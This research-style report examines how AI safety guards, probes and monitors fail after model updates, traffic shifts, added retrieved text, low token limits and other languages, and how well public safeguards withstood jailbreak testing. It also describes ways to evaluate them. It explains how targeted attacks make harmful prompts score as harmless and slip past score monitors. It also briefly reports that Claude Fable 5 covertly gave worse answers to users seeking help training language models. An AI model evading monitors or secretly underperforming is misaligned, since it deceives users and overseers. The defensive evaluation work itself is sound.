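| 0.02 in each of 4,096 coordinates | 1.28 | 52° |

The paper's equations show that its Gaussian drift adds noise to each coordinate of an embedding, and its embeddings had 896 or 1,024 coordinates. A typical coordinate of a unit vector with 896 coordinates is only about 0.033, so noise of 0.02 is more than half as large as the number it disturbs. Noise of this size turned the embeddings by more than 30 degrees. The near-chance result of 49.75% comes from larger noise, $\sigma = 0.028$, which turned them by about 40 degrees.

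Sahoo and colleagues also tried a "directional" drift, which adds the same vector of length $\sigma$ to every embedding. This does turn the embeddings by about one degree at $\sigma = 0.02$. They report that every kind of drift they tried brought the ROC-AUC close to 50% at the largest magnitude, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula for directional drift. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so adding the same vector to every embedding shifts every score by nearly the same amount. The ranking of the comments, and therefore the ROC-AUC, should hardly change. The shift could still make many verdicts wrong by moving most scores to one side of the threshold.

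The team measured no real model updates, and the first open question it lists is how much embeddings drift in production. It also concluded that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic and harmless texts harder to separate. But it compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to a tuned model with 4 billion, so size could explain the difference.

### What real updates do to a probe

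In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes on actual successors of the models they were trained on. He trained probes to detect harmful requests, using four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models that developers had made from the same base: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1.

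The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes worked about as well as before. Their ROC-AUC changed by −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points on prompts of the kind used for training, and by −1.5 to +5.3 points on an independent set. The size of the turn did not predict the change in accuracy.

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also compared the activations for individual prompts, which is closer to what Sahoo and colleagues disturbed. The reasoning models' activations had turned by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, a range that includes the 31 degrees of the simulated noise. In models trained further by reinforcement learning alone, the activations had turned by only about one degree, and the probes' ROC-AUC changed by at most 0.2 points.

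The simulated noise probably did more damage because it was drawn separately for each comment, which scrambled their ranking. An update applies the same new weights to every input, so the activations of similar prompts tend to shift together. Shifts at right angles to a probe's weights also don't change its score. But Tsatsos tested only two ways of making a successor model and no attacks, so a probe could keep its ROC-AUC and still become easier to evade.

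Developers sometimes use a probe's score to train the main model to produce answers the probe rates as harmless, and this kind of update does defeat a probe that is left unchanged. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the activations of a Llama 3 model trained this way crossed the probe's fixed boundary within the first few training steps. Probes that the researchers refitted during training rotated by up to about 90 degrees and kept working. Refitting the probe at all mattered more than whether they adjusted the old one or fitted a new one from scratch.

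Where in the text a probe reads may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied probes that identify who wrote a text. Probes that read activations within the text performed almost as well when transferred between the base and final models. At the last position, even probes trained on the final model often performed worse than those trained on the base model. Identifying authorship differs from detecting harm, but many safety probes also read the last few tokens.

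### A new model writes different answers

How well a guard checks answers depends on which model wrote them, even if the guard has no access to that model's activations. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the same guards on answers from ten chat models. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 60.0% on answers from Llama 2 and 91.2% on answers from Starling.

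Part of that range may come from how often each model answers harmfully, because F1 depends on the share of answers that are harmful. A guard that catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 84% if half of the answers are harmful, but only 59% if a tenth are. Replacing the main model can therefore lower the guard's F1 score simply because the new model gives fewer harmful answers.

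### Extra text around the request

Many services look up documents related to a question and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the guard reads the whole prompt, switching this feature on changes its input. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong.

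Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of the requests. Every request was harmful, and about nine in ten of the changes were from unsafe to safe, so on net the guard missed about 19 more per 100 requests. One passage was enough to cause much of this instability.

On harmless requests, the added passages changed about 14% of verdicts, mostly by correcting false positives. This suggests that the passages pushed the guards towards "safe" whatever the request was. An operator who looked only at complaints from ordinary users might mistake the shift for an improvement.

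Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts in several cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes on harmful requests was for the worse. More reasoning helped GPT-oss-120B slightly. The smaller GPT-oss-20B reached its token limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases.

A guard can fail badly if its token limit is too low for it to return a verdict. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports this problem in reasoning models that rate how dangerous a prompt is. With a limit of 16 tokens, three models from OpenAI and Google returned no score for any of 100 prompts. When the limit was 500 tokens, they scored nearly all of the prompts and separated harmful from harmless perfectly.

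Between these limits, a guard can pass a simple check and still fail on attacks. At 80 tokens, the curve Leong fitted for OpenAI's o3 implies valid scores for more than 99% of simple harmless prompts, but only 13% of harmful prompts with an attack string attached received one. The harmful prompts were also longer, which may explain some of the difference. Leong's software recorded a missing score as "unsafe", but if a system counts it as "safe", lowering the token limit to save money could let attacks through.

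### New languages

Expanding a service to another country can expose a gap in the guard's training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard can score well in English but much worse in other languages because nobody has exercised its decision boundary in them. Its developers therefore tracked their guard's performance on about 29,000 examples in 17 languages.

Leong found a gap of this kind in general-purpose models used as guards. GPT-4o mini recognised 41 of 49 attacked prompts in English but 31 of 49 in Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition rate was lower than in English by about 20 percentage points in Mandarin and 8 in Arabic. These samples are too small to rank languages, but they show that testing in English can't replace testing in other languages.

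### The same threshold on different traffic

Tsatsos's probes kept their ROC-AUC across model changes, but their thresholds worked less well. The same probes, at the same default threshold, flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. ROC-AUC doesn't reflect such a change because it measures only the order of the scores.

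Changing the inputs had an even larger effect than changing the model. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem when they set thresholds on short prompts and tested them on long ones.

Ordinary traffic can also change for reasons unrelated to attackers. Leong trained a small classifier to recognise harmful prompts, and it labelled 62% of creative-writing prompts as unsafe. If a company added a story-writing feature to a service that used this classifier, false positives would rise sharply, and the company would face pressure to raise the threshold for everyone.

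Even if a guard's error rates stay the same, the share of its flags that are correct depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a guard catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. If 10,000 of a million requests are harmful, about 49% of its flags are correct. If only 100 are harmful, fewer than 1% are correct, and reviewers may stop taking the flags seriously.

### Detecting that the traffic has changed

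Correct labels usually arrive late or never, so operators would like to detect trouble from the scores alone. Leong tested a standard method. It stores a reference sample of scores from normal traffic and compares it with the most recent 100 or 200 scores. For every possible score $v$, it calculates the share of scores at or below $v$ in each group, then takes the largest difference:

$$D = \max_v \big|F_{\text{recent}}(v) - F_{\text{reference}}(v)\big|.$$

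If 95% of the reference scores were at most 0.2, but only 60% of recent scores are, $D$ is at least 0.35. The system raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a limit chosen using traffic that hasn't changed.

The experiment had 800 runs: 20 random repetitions of each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window sizes. Every test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, such as reworded harmful requests or public jailbreaks. The method succeeded in 694 runs (86.8%), meaning it raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching unchanged stream. With the smaller window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The system eventually raised an alarm on every changed stream, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. Leong corrected two errors in the code and repeated all 800 runs in October 2026, which changed the detection rate by only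 0.2 percentage points.

The task was fairly easy because the traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation with a steady mixture, the method detected 80% of cases only when at least a fifth of the traffic came from the changed source. An attacker who sends a few hundred prompts to a service with millions of users would stay far below that share. Other detectors detected a 4% share in the simulation, but only after more than 900 prompts, and one behaved inconsistently on more realistic traffic.

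The detector's false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of harmless traffic. When Leong added sources such as programming questions and creative writing, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on a representative sample brought it down to 2.6%.

### Conformal calibration

After an alarm, the operator still has to decide how far to trust the guard's verdicts. Conformal calibration is a way to decide when a verdict is too uncertain to use. For a target of 90%, it works like this:

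1. Collect, say, 99 inputs with known labels that the guard did not see in training.
2. For each input, subtract the probability the guard gave to the correct label from 1. A large result means that the guard did badly on that input.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as a cut-off $q$.
4. For a new input, keep every label for which 1 minus the guard's probability is at most $q$.
5. If one label remains, use it. If both or neither remain, send the input to a person or another check.

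The new input's result for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the old results, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The method therefore keeps the correct label at least 90% of the time. This share is called the method's coverage.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new input with any calibration input would not change the probabilities. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing the input for its effect on the guard. Suppose $q = 0.7$ and an attack lowers the guard's probability of "unsafe" to 0.01. The result for "unsafe" is then 0.99, which is above $q$, so the method discards that label. It keeps only "safe", whose result is 0.01, and does not send the input for review.

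Even without an attacker, the 90% is only an average over all traffic. If 1% of requests are harmful, a guard that labels everything "safe" has 99% coverage but misses every harmful request.

Statisticians can partly adjust for ordinary changes in traffic by giving more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new ones. The ideal weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

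which says how much more common an input like $x$ has become. Leong estimated these weights by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The table shows the coverage when the new inputs were reworded harmful prompts.

| Guard | Before the change | After the change | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
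| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Recalibration failed for Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Each input had hundreds or thousands of activations, but there were only 300 calibration examples, so the extra classifier could separate old inputs from new ones perfectly. It scored every old input as unlike the new ones, so all the old inputs got the same minimum weight and the weighting had no effect. In a test with public jailbreaks, compressing each input's activations to 32 numbers raised coverage to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

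Those recoveries may be less useful than they look, because coverage rises if the method keeps both labels more often, and Leong did not measure how many inputs would then have needed review. The calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones were all labelled harmful, so the test departed from the theory's assumptions even before any attack. Some of the reworded prompts were refusals by the model doing the rewording, which makes the low coverage figures somewhat worse than they should be.

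### What confidence scores can and cannot reveal

A guard fails silently when it keeps returning verdicts that look ordinary but are wrong. In the simulation by Sahoo and colleagues, accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. The exact share of errors that were confident is uncertain. The paper reports 72%, but it also reports that 38.4% of all test comments received confident wrong verdicts, which at that accuracy would be about 80% of the errors.

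An operator who compared scores with a stored reference might well notice such a fall in confidence, but would need labelled examples to tell whether accuracy was now 80% or 52%.

Guards are often overconfident to begin with. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards and found that several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8%, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 34.9 percentage points on average. Operators can rescale the confidence scores to match accuracy better on labelled data. Temperature scaling, a common method, changes the confidence but not which label is more probable, so it does not by itself stop more attacks.

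Score monitoring is weakest against a successful targeted attack, because such an attack makes a harmful prompt score like a harmless one. Leong streamed 22 attack prompts designed to fool the DeBERTa classifier, which scored most of them at about 0.01. The monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs.

A second guard can sometimes catch attacks that the first one misses. In another test, 49 attacked prompts got past DeBERTa, and Llama Guard's scores differed enough from DeBERTa's to raise an alarm on 37 of them. This works only while the attacker ignores the second guard. When Leong attacked two related classifiers together, with full access to both, the attack succeeded on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged.

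## How have safeguards in public use held up under attack and after changes?

The best-protected AI systems use several guards at once, and testers have still got past them. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced what it believes is the first automated attack to beat Constitutional Classifiers, the guards around Anthropic's Claude models, as well as an input classifier from OpenAI. Until then, people had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system and had fully succeeded once. That record was good evidence that the system was hard for a person to break, but it is weaker evidence of the system's security now that software can search for attacks.

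Companies change their safeguards every few months, so much of the public record describes versions no longer in use. The record can show whether a version withstood the people and programs that attacked it. Telling whether a change made a safeguard stronger or weaker is much harder, because the attackers, the test rules and the main model usually changed too.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. To test safeguards, its staff posed as attackers and tried to extract answers that the developer's policy forbids. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. AISI works with developers to fix such weaknesses, and some of these attacks have probably stopped working since.

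In AISI's biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart, the effort needed to break the safeguards rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. The later system also required a new attack instead of a published one. AISI links this progress to extra layers of protection, such as better refusal training and real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of universal jailbreaks.

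This roughly fortyfold increase could be too high or too low. The ten minutes don't include the time spent developing the public attack, which makes the increase look larger. But the testers had six more months of practice when they attacked the later system, which probably made the increase look smaller. AISI doesn't name the two systems, and they may come from different companies. The comparison therefore shows that by 2025 at least one developer had built a system that was much harder to attack, but it doesn't measure how an update affected any one system.

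Other systems and other kinds of harm had improved far less. Davies gave figures of about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI says such gaps arise because developers design some monitors for a single category of harm, and because categories with few legitimate uses are easier to block without disrupting ordinary users. Protection was uneven even within a category, and AISI found malicious requests that a system answered without any jailbreak. Treating seven hours as the strength of a whole system would therefore badly overestimate its protection against most other misuse.

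More capable models were not reliably harder to attack either. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. A straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its defences.

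An operator can weaken a safeguard without changing it by upgrading the main model to a more capable one. If the new model can process a language or encoding that a smaller monitor can't, an attacker can use that language or encoding to hold a conversation the monitor can't interpret.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder still to protect. Davies reported that they were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals or switch off an added monitor, and the developer can't fix copies that people already have. The *Trends Report* mentioned early evidence that developers could help by leaving harmful material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI tested this method on open-weight protein models. It found the filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", so users could undo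 the protection by training the model further.

### Three versions of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published results from human testing of three successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. They are named after a written "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses that list to write training examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

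In 2024 Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype safeguard. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* paper reports that 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on this over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. Because the prototype refused too many harmless requests, Anthropic built a revised version that refused far fewer.

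Anthropic then put the revised version online for a week in February 2025, with eight levels of forbidden questions. By its account, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with the system, spending about 3,700 hours in total. Four people passed all eight levels, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

The prototype's clean record therefore didn't carry over to the revision. Whether its robustness did is a separate matter, and the two totals are too small to settle it. Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate of $r$ per hour of attack. The chance of finding none in $t$ hours is $e^{-rt}$. If the prototype had been exactly as easy to break as the revision, with one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the chance that 3,000 hours would have produced none is

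$$e^{-3000/3700} \approx 0.44.$$

The results are thus compatible with no loss of robustness or with a considerable loss, which would not be surprising in a version that Anthropic had changed to refuse less. The hours aren't really comparable, because different people attacked the two versions and had to answer different sets of questions to win. To find out whether the revision was weaker, Anthropic would have had to give similar attackers the same task on both versions.

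The 2026 successor has two stages, and the inexpensive first one passes suspicious exchanges to the more accurate second one instead of refusing. As Anthropic explains, the first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users. Let $f_1$ be the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage flags, and $f_2$ the share of those that the second stage then blocks. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the same shares for harmful exchanges. Then

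$$\text{harmless exchanges blocked} = f_1 f_2, \qquad \text{harmful exchanges blocked} = c_1 c_2.$$

With illustrative values of 5% for $f_1$ and 1% for $f_2$, the system would block only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. However, the detection rates for attacks also multiply. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system stops about 93%, because an attacker needs to fool only one stage. A later change to the first stage, such as a higher threshold, could therefore weaken the whole system even if the second stage stays the same.

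Cunningham and colleagues report that people spent 1,700 hours attacking the successor and made about 198,000 attempts. The attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

| Version | Hours of human attack | Universal jailbreaks | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | over 3,000 | 0 | too much for practical use |
| Revision, February 2025 | about 3,700 | 1 | 0.38% |
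| Successor, 2026 | 1,700 | 0 | 0.05% |

By the same formula, a system no stronger than the 2025 revision would have had a 63% chance of getting through 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak, so finding none is weak evidence that the successor is stronger. A better reason to think so is that the successor processes the request and the answer together.

Anthropic measured the successor's refusals on a large amount of ordinary traffic, so the drop in refusals is much more certain than any difference in resistance to attack. Public evidence about safeguards is often stronger on refusals than on resistance to attack, because companies see millions of harmless requests a day but very few skilled attackers.

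AISI said its automated attack targeted the system that had withstood the 3,700 hours. That description fits the 2025 revision, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the same attack would beat the successor.

### One set of static attacks on four companies' models

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives the clearest comparison between companies, because Timm and colleagues tested every model with the same 1,500 combinations of static attacks and the same 360 goals. They ran the tests in June and July 2026. The table counts jailbreaks that reached the 75% mark in at least one of the five areas of harm.

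| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert did not tailor the attacks to any particular model, yet 77% of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance or a few disputed goals can't explain so large a gap. The reasoning settings didn't give Claude and GPT an advantage either. FAR.AI first screened them at a medium level of reasoning and ran Grok and Gemini at a high level, which usually makes a model harder to jailbreak.

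The dollar figures are less reliable. Timm and colleagues note that other estimation methods give different amounts, though the order of the models stays the same.

Finding no successes also doesn't rule out a large number of working attacks. With no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations, the 95% upper bound on the share that would work is about 0.3%. FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so if the random draw represented them evenly, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist. An attacker would rarely find one by picking at random, but might with a good search method.

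The automated judge may also have missed some successes. In biology, it missed 33% of the answers that people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. If it missed that share for every jailbreak, one that worked on every biology goal would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count. Ten jailbreaks did reach 75% on an older Grok model, so the miss rate must have varied. Even so, finding no successful jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence that the safeguards held than finding none in cyber, where the judge missed 11%.

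The largest gap in the test is that Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, because running such searches on all the goals and models would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. AISI's automated attack was among those excluded. They also tested only direct chat, so the results don't cover agents that read files or use tools over many steps.

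AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that held up in FAR.AI's test. The weakness may have arisen after the test, or the test suite may have missed it. Both results can be correct, since a model can resist 1,500 fixed combinations and fail against an attack outside them.

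FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls its test "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The results for Grok and Gemini are therefore more informative than the two zeros, because they show that anyone using fairly ordinary techniques could have broken Grok and Gemini in July. According to Timm and colleagues, other companies had already described and deployed defences that would have helped. They attribute the strength of Claude and GPT to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July.

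### Claude Fable 5 from June to August 2026

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 several times in the model's first two months. At its release in June 2026, its filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. When a request triggers a filter, the service sends it to a less capable Claude model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, almost all biology questions triggered a fallback (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

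The first change came within days. Fable 5 had been giving worse answers to people who asked for help training advanced language models, without telling them. After strong criticism, Anthropic began openly handing these requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Honest users can now see which model is answering, but attackers can also see which attempts the filter caught and use that to plan the next one. The same change to a filter against weapons or hacking might make it easier to attack, even if it still caught the same requests.

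Around the same time, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply code to exploit one. Their report prompted the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a restricted version of the same underlying model. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the government's reason was national security concerns about the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. After reviewing the technique, the company maintained that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities".

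The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 19 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, according to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic expected any answers that got through to lack the detail an attacker would need.

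This test compares two versions, but only on one technique, which Anthropic chose because it had beaten the old version. Such a test can show that a patch repaired a known failure, but it can't detect a robustness negative flip because it includes no attack that the old version had resisted. It also doesn't show how the classifier handles variations on the technique. Such variations were somewhat harder for the patched guard of Peng and colleagues.

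Part of the improvement came from blocking more in general. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In a later post, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. With a wide margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic can adjust the margin like the threshold of a guard model, and pressure from frustrated programmers would be a reason to narrow it. If Anthropic did so, the 99% figure would need to be checked again.

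The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, also examined the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers called them "extraordinarily strong". This is useful outside support, but without attack counts, readers can't determine how much stronger the July version was than the June one.

In August, Anthropic loosened a different part of the system, the rules that determine which biology content the classifier allows. Biology is hard to filter because legitimate and dangerous work overlap. Constantin gives the example of a live vaccine, which scientists can't develop without growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic rewrote the rules over several weeks and announced on 6 August that the change had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology now get through far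 more often. The filters still cover fields such as virology and toxicology.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else. A missed attack would therefore be more serious than with a weaker model, which gave Anthropic a strong reason for its earlier caution.

The 85% figure describes ordinary traffic and doesn't measure how well the new filter stops attacks. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 biology requests in some period, ten of them harmful, and the new filter blocks 150. Those 150 could include all ten harmful requests, in which case the update removed only false positives, or none of them, and the cut would be 85% either way. A rewritten rule set can be more precise and still catch just as much, which was evidently Anthropic's aim, but confirming that it succeeded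 would require testing both versions with attacks.

A filter that blocks nearly everything also protects against attacks its designers never thought of. In June, someone who disguised a dangerous question as basic biology would have gained nothing, because the filter blocked basic biology too. After August, a good enough disguise could help, so the classifier's ability to tell dangerous questions from basic biology became much more important.

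FAR.AI's good result for Fable 5 doesn't settle this, because the team tested the model in the week of 13 July, when it had the new cyber classifier but still had the old biology rules. The system then sent almost every biology question to a fallback model, so it is less impressive that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology. The fallback model had also changed by August. In July it was Opus 4.8, which also resisted FAR.AI's attacks, but Constantin names Opus 5, which was not in the July test. The July score is good evidence about the July system, but applying it to the August system assumes that the changes to the biology rules and the fallback model made no difference.

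### The same tests on successive models

FAR.AI's results for two versions of Grok come closest to a controlled comparison. Timm and colleagues attacked Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later. They used the same attack combinations and goals, and set both models to a high level of reasoning.

Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random attacks found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. A company could truthfully have announced that it had eliminated every known biology jailbreak in the suite, and users and regulators might have taken this to mean that the whole model had become safer.

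The comparison is imperfect, partly because FAR.AI allowed Grok 4.3 up to 8,192 tokens per answer and Grok 4.5 up to 30,000. Longer answers could contain more harmful detail and raise the newer model's score. But fewer than 0.1% of answers under the lower limit may have been cut off, so the different limits probably had little effect. The judge's high miss rate in biology also makes the fall from ten to zero less certain, since a small drop in the attacks' success rate could have moved all ten below the 75% mark. The published totals don't show how many individual attacks stopped working and how many began to work, so they can't be used to count robustness negative flips.

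Old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is, as Mitra's replays on Gemma showed. That problem should be smaller here, because the expert had not optimised the attacks against Grok 4.3. It also would not explain the result, because it would make Grok 4.5 look safer, and Grok 4.5 looked no safer overall even though nobody had adapted the attacks to it.

F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* reports a similar result from a separate test. Grok 4.5 scored 45.20 on the company's security index, the lowest of any model on its list, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3. F5 sells security products, so it has an interest in such findings, and its index may measure different things from FAR.AI's test. But both organisations, using different methods, found that the newer Grok was no harder to attack overall. Grok 4.5 also had the highest capability score of any xAI model on F5's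 list, which is consistent with AISI's finding that capability is a poor predictor of robustness.

FAR.AI's other pairs are much less informative. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5, nor in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. When both versions resist every attack in a suite, the suite can't show which is stronger, or whether the newer one has become less resistant to other attacks. Testers then need harder attacks. Franco (2026), for instance, used a language model to attack Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

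Long-running testing programmes could eventually provide better evidence about updates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, applies one set of tests for chemical misuse and another for biological misuse to each new model. It had results for 54 models by November 2026. Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions, keeps the test items private, and reports the chance that a safeguard breaks within one attempt.

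For chemical misuse, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. If an update doubled Astra's rate to 2.8%, the attacker would need only about 25 attempts. Most users would never notice such a change, but a tester who ran the same attacks often enough on both versions could measure it.

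## What has to be tested again after an update?

After an update, an operator has to find out which attacks now succeed that used to fail, and whether the new version blocks more harmless requests. Both questions require a comparison with the old version, so the operator has to keep its weights, prompt template, thresholds and main model in working order. A thorough retest has five steps:

1. Replay every attack that ever succeeded against an earlier version. This catches old weaknesses that have come back, for example because retraining overwrote a patch. It can't find new ones, as Mitra's replays on Gemma 3 showed.
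2. Run new adaptive attacks against both versions, with the same method and budget. This catches weaknesses that only the new version has. Testers should also try each successful attack on the other version, because an attack that works on both exploits a weakness older than the update. An automated search may fail to rediscover a jailbreak that took a person months to find, so it can't replace the replay.
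3. Compare the results attack by attack. This catches robustness negative flips, which totals can hide.
4. Compare the versions at the same false positive rate. Otherwise a new guard can look more robust merely because it blocks more of everything.
5. Test the whole system as users will meet it, with its real formatting, retrieved documents, languages, token limits and fallback models. This catches failures between the parts, such as a guard that runs out of tokens before it reaches a verdict. Tests of the guard alone would miss them.

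A whole-system test can miss a failure in one layer if another layer is strong. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, asks for versions as close as possible to the deployed configuration, including safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters, to measure what a model can do once someone gets past them. An operator can go further and test the system with one layer switched off at a time.

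If people carry out the attacks, half of them should start with the old version and half with the new, without knowing which is which. Otherwise the version they attack second will look weaker because they have had practice.

For the fourth step, suppose an old guard catches 95% of attacks and flags 0.5% of harmless requests, while its replacement catches 97% and flags 1%. The old guard might also have caught 97% at a lower threshold. To find out, testers adjust both thresholds until each guard flags 0.5% of the same sample of harmless requests, then count the missed attacks again. They also need results at the thresholds the operator will use. The sample has to be large, because even if a guard flags ten of 10,000 harmless requests, its true false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. A language model trained to refuse has no threshold to adjust, so testers can only report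 its two error rates together.

### Comparing two versions attack by attack

Suppose testers run the same $n$ attacks against both versions. Let $b$ be the number that failed against the old version but succeed against the new one, and $c$ the number that used to succeed but now fail. Attacks with the same result on both versions don't help to show which is stronger. If the versions are equally robust overall, each of the other $b + c$ attacks is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

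$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

When at least a few dozen results differ, chance alone pushes this number above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. When fewer differ, testers can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

In the image experiments of Angioni and colleagues, 105 images lost protection after one update and 173 gained it. McNemar's test gives $68^2/278 \approx 16.6$, so the overall improvement was almost certainly real. For another update the result was 0.016, which is no sign of an overall change, even though 124 images lost protection and 126 gained it. The test doesn't measure whether such losses are acceptable, so someone also has to look through the $b$ attacks. If most of them are requests for help with nerve agents, that may be reason enough to stop a release that improved the total.

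The same attack on a language model can fail once and succeed the next time. Suppose each of 1,000 attacks has a 10% chance of success on both the old and new versions. If testers try each attack once per version, about 90 will fail on the old version but succeed on the new one, and about 90 will do the reverse, even though robustness hasn't changed. Testers can measure this noise by running the attacks twice on the old version and comparing the results. They can then repeat each attack that succeeded only on the new version, say 20 times on each version, to see which losses of robustness are real.

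### How many attempts are enough?

A small test will usually miss a small loss of robustness. If testers use separate, independent attempts for each version, and the attack success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed per version is about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

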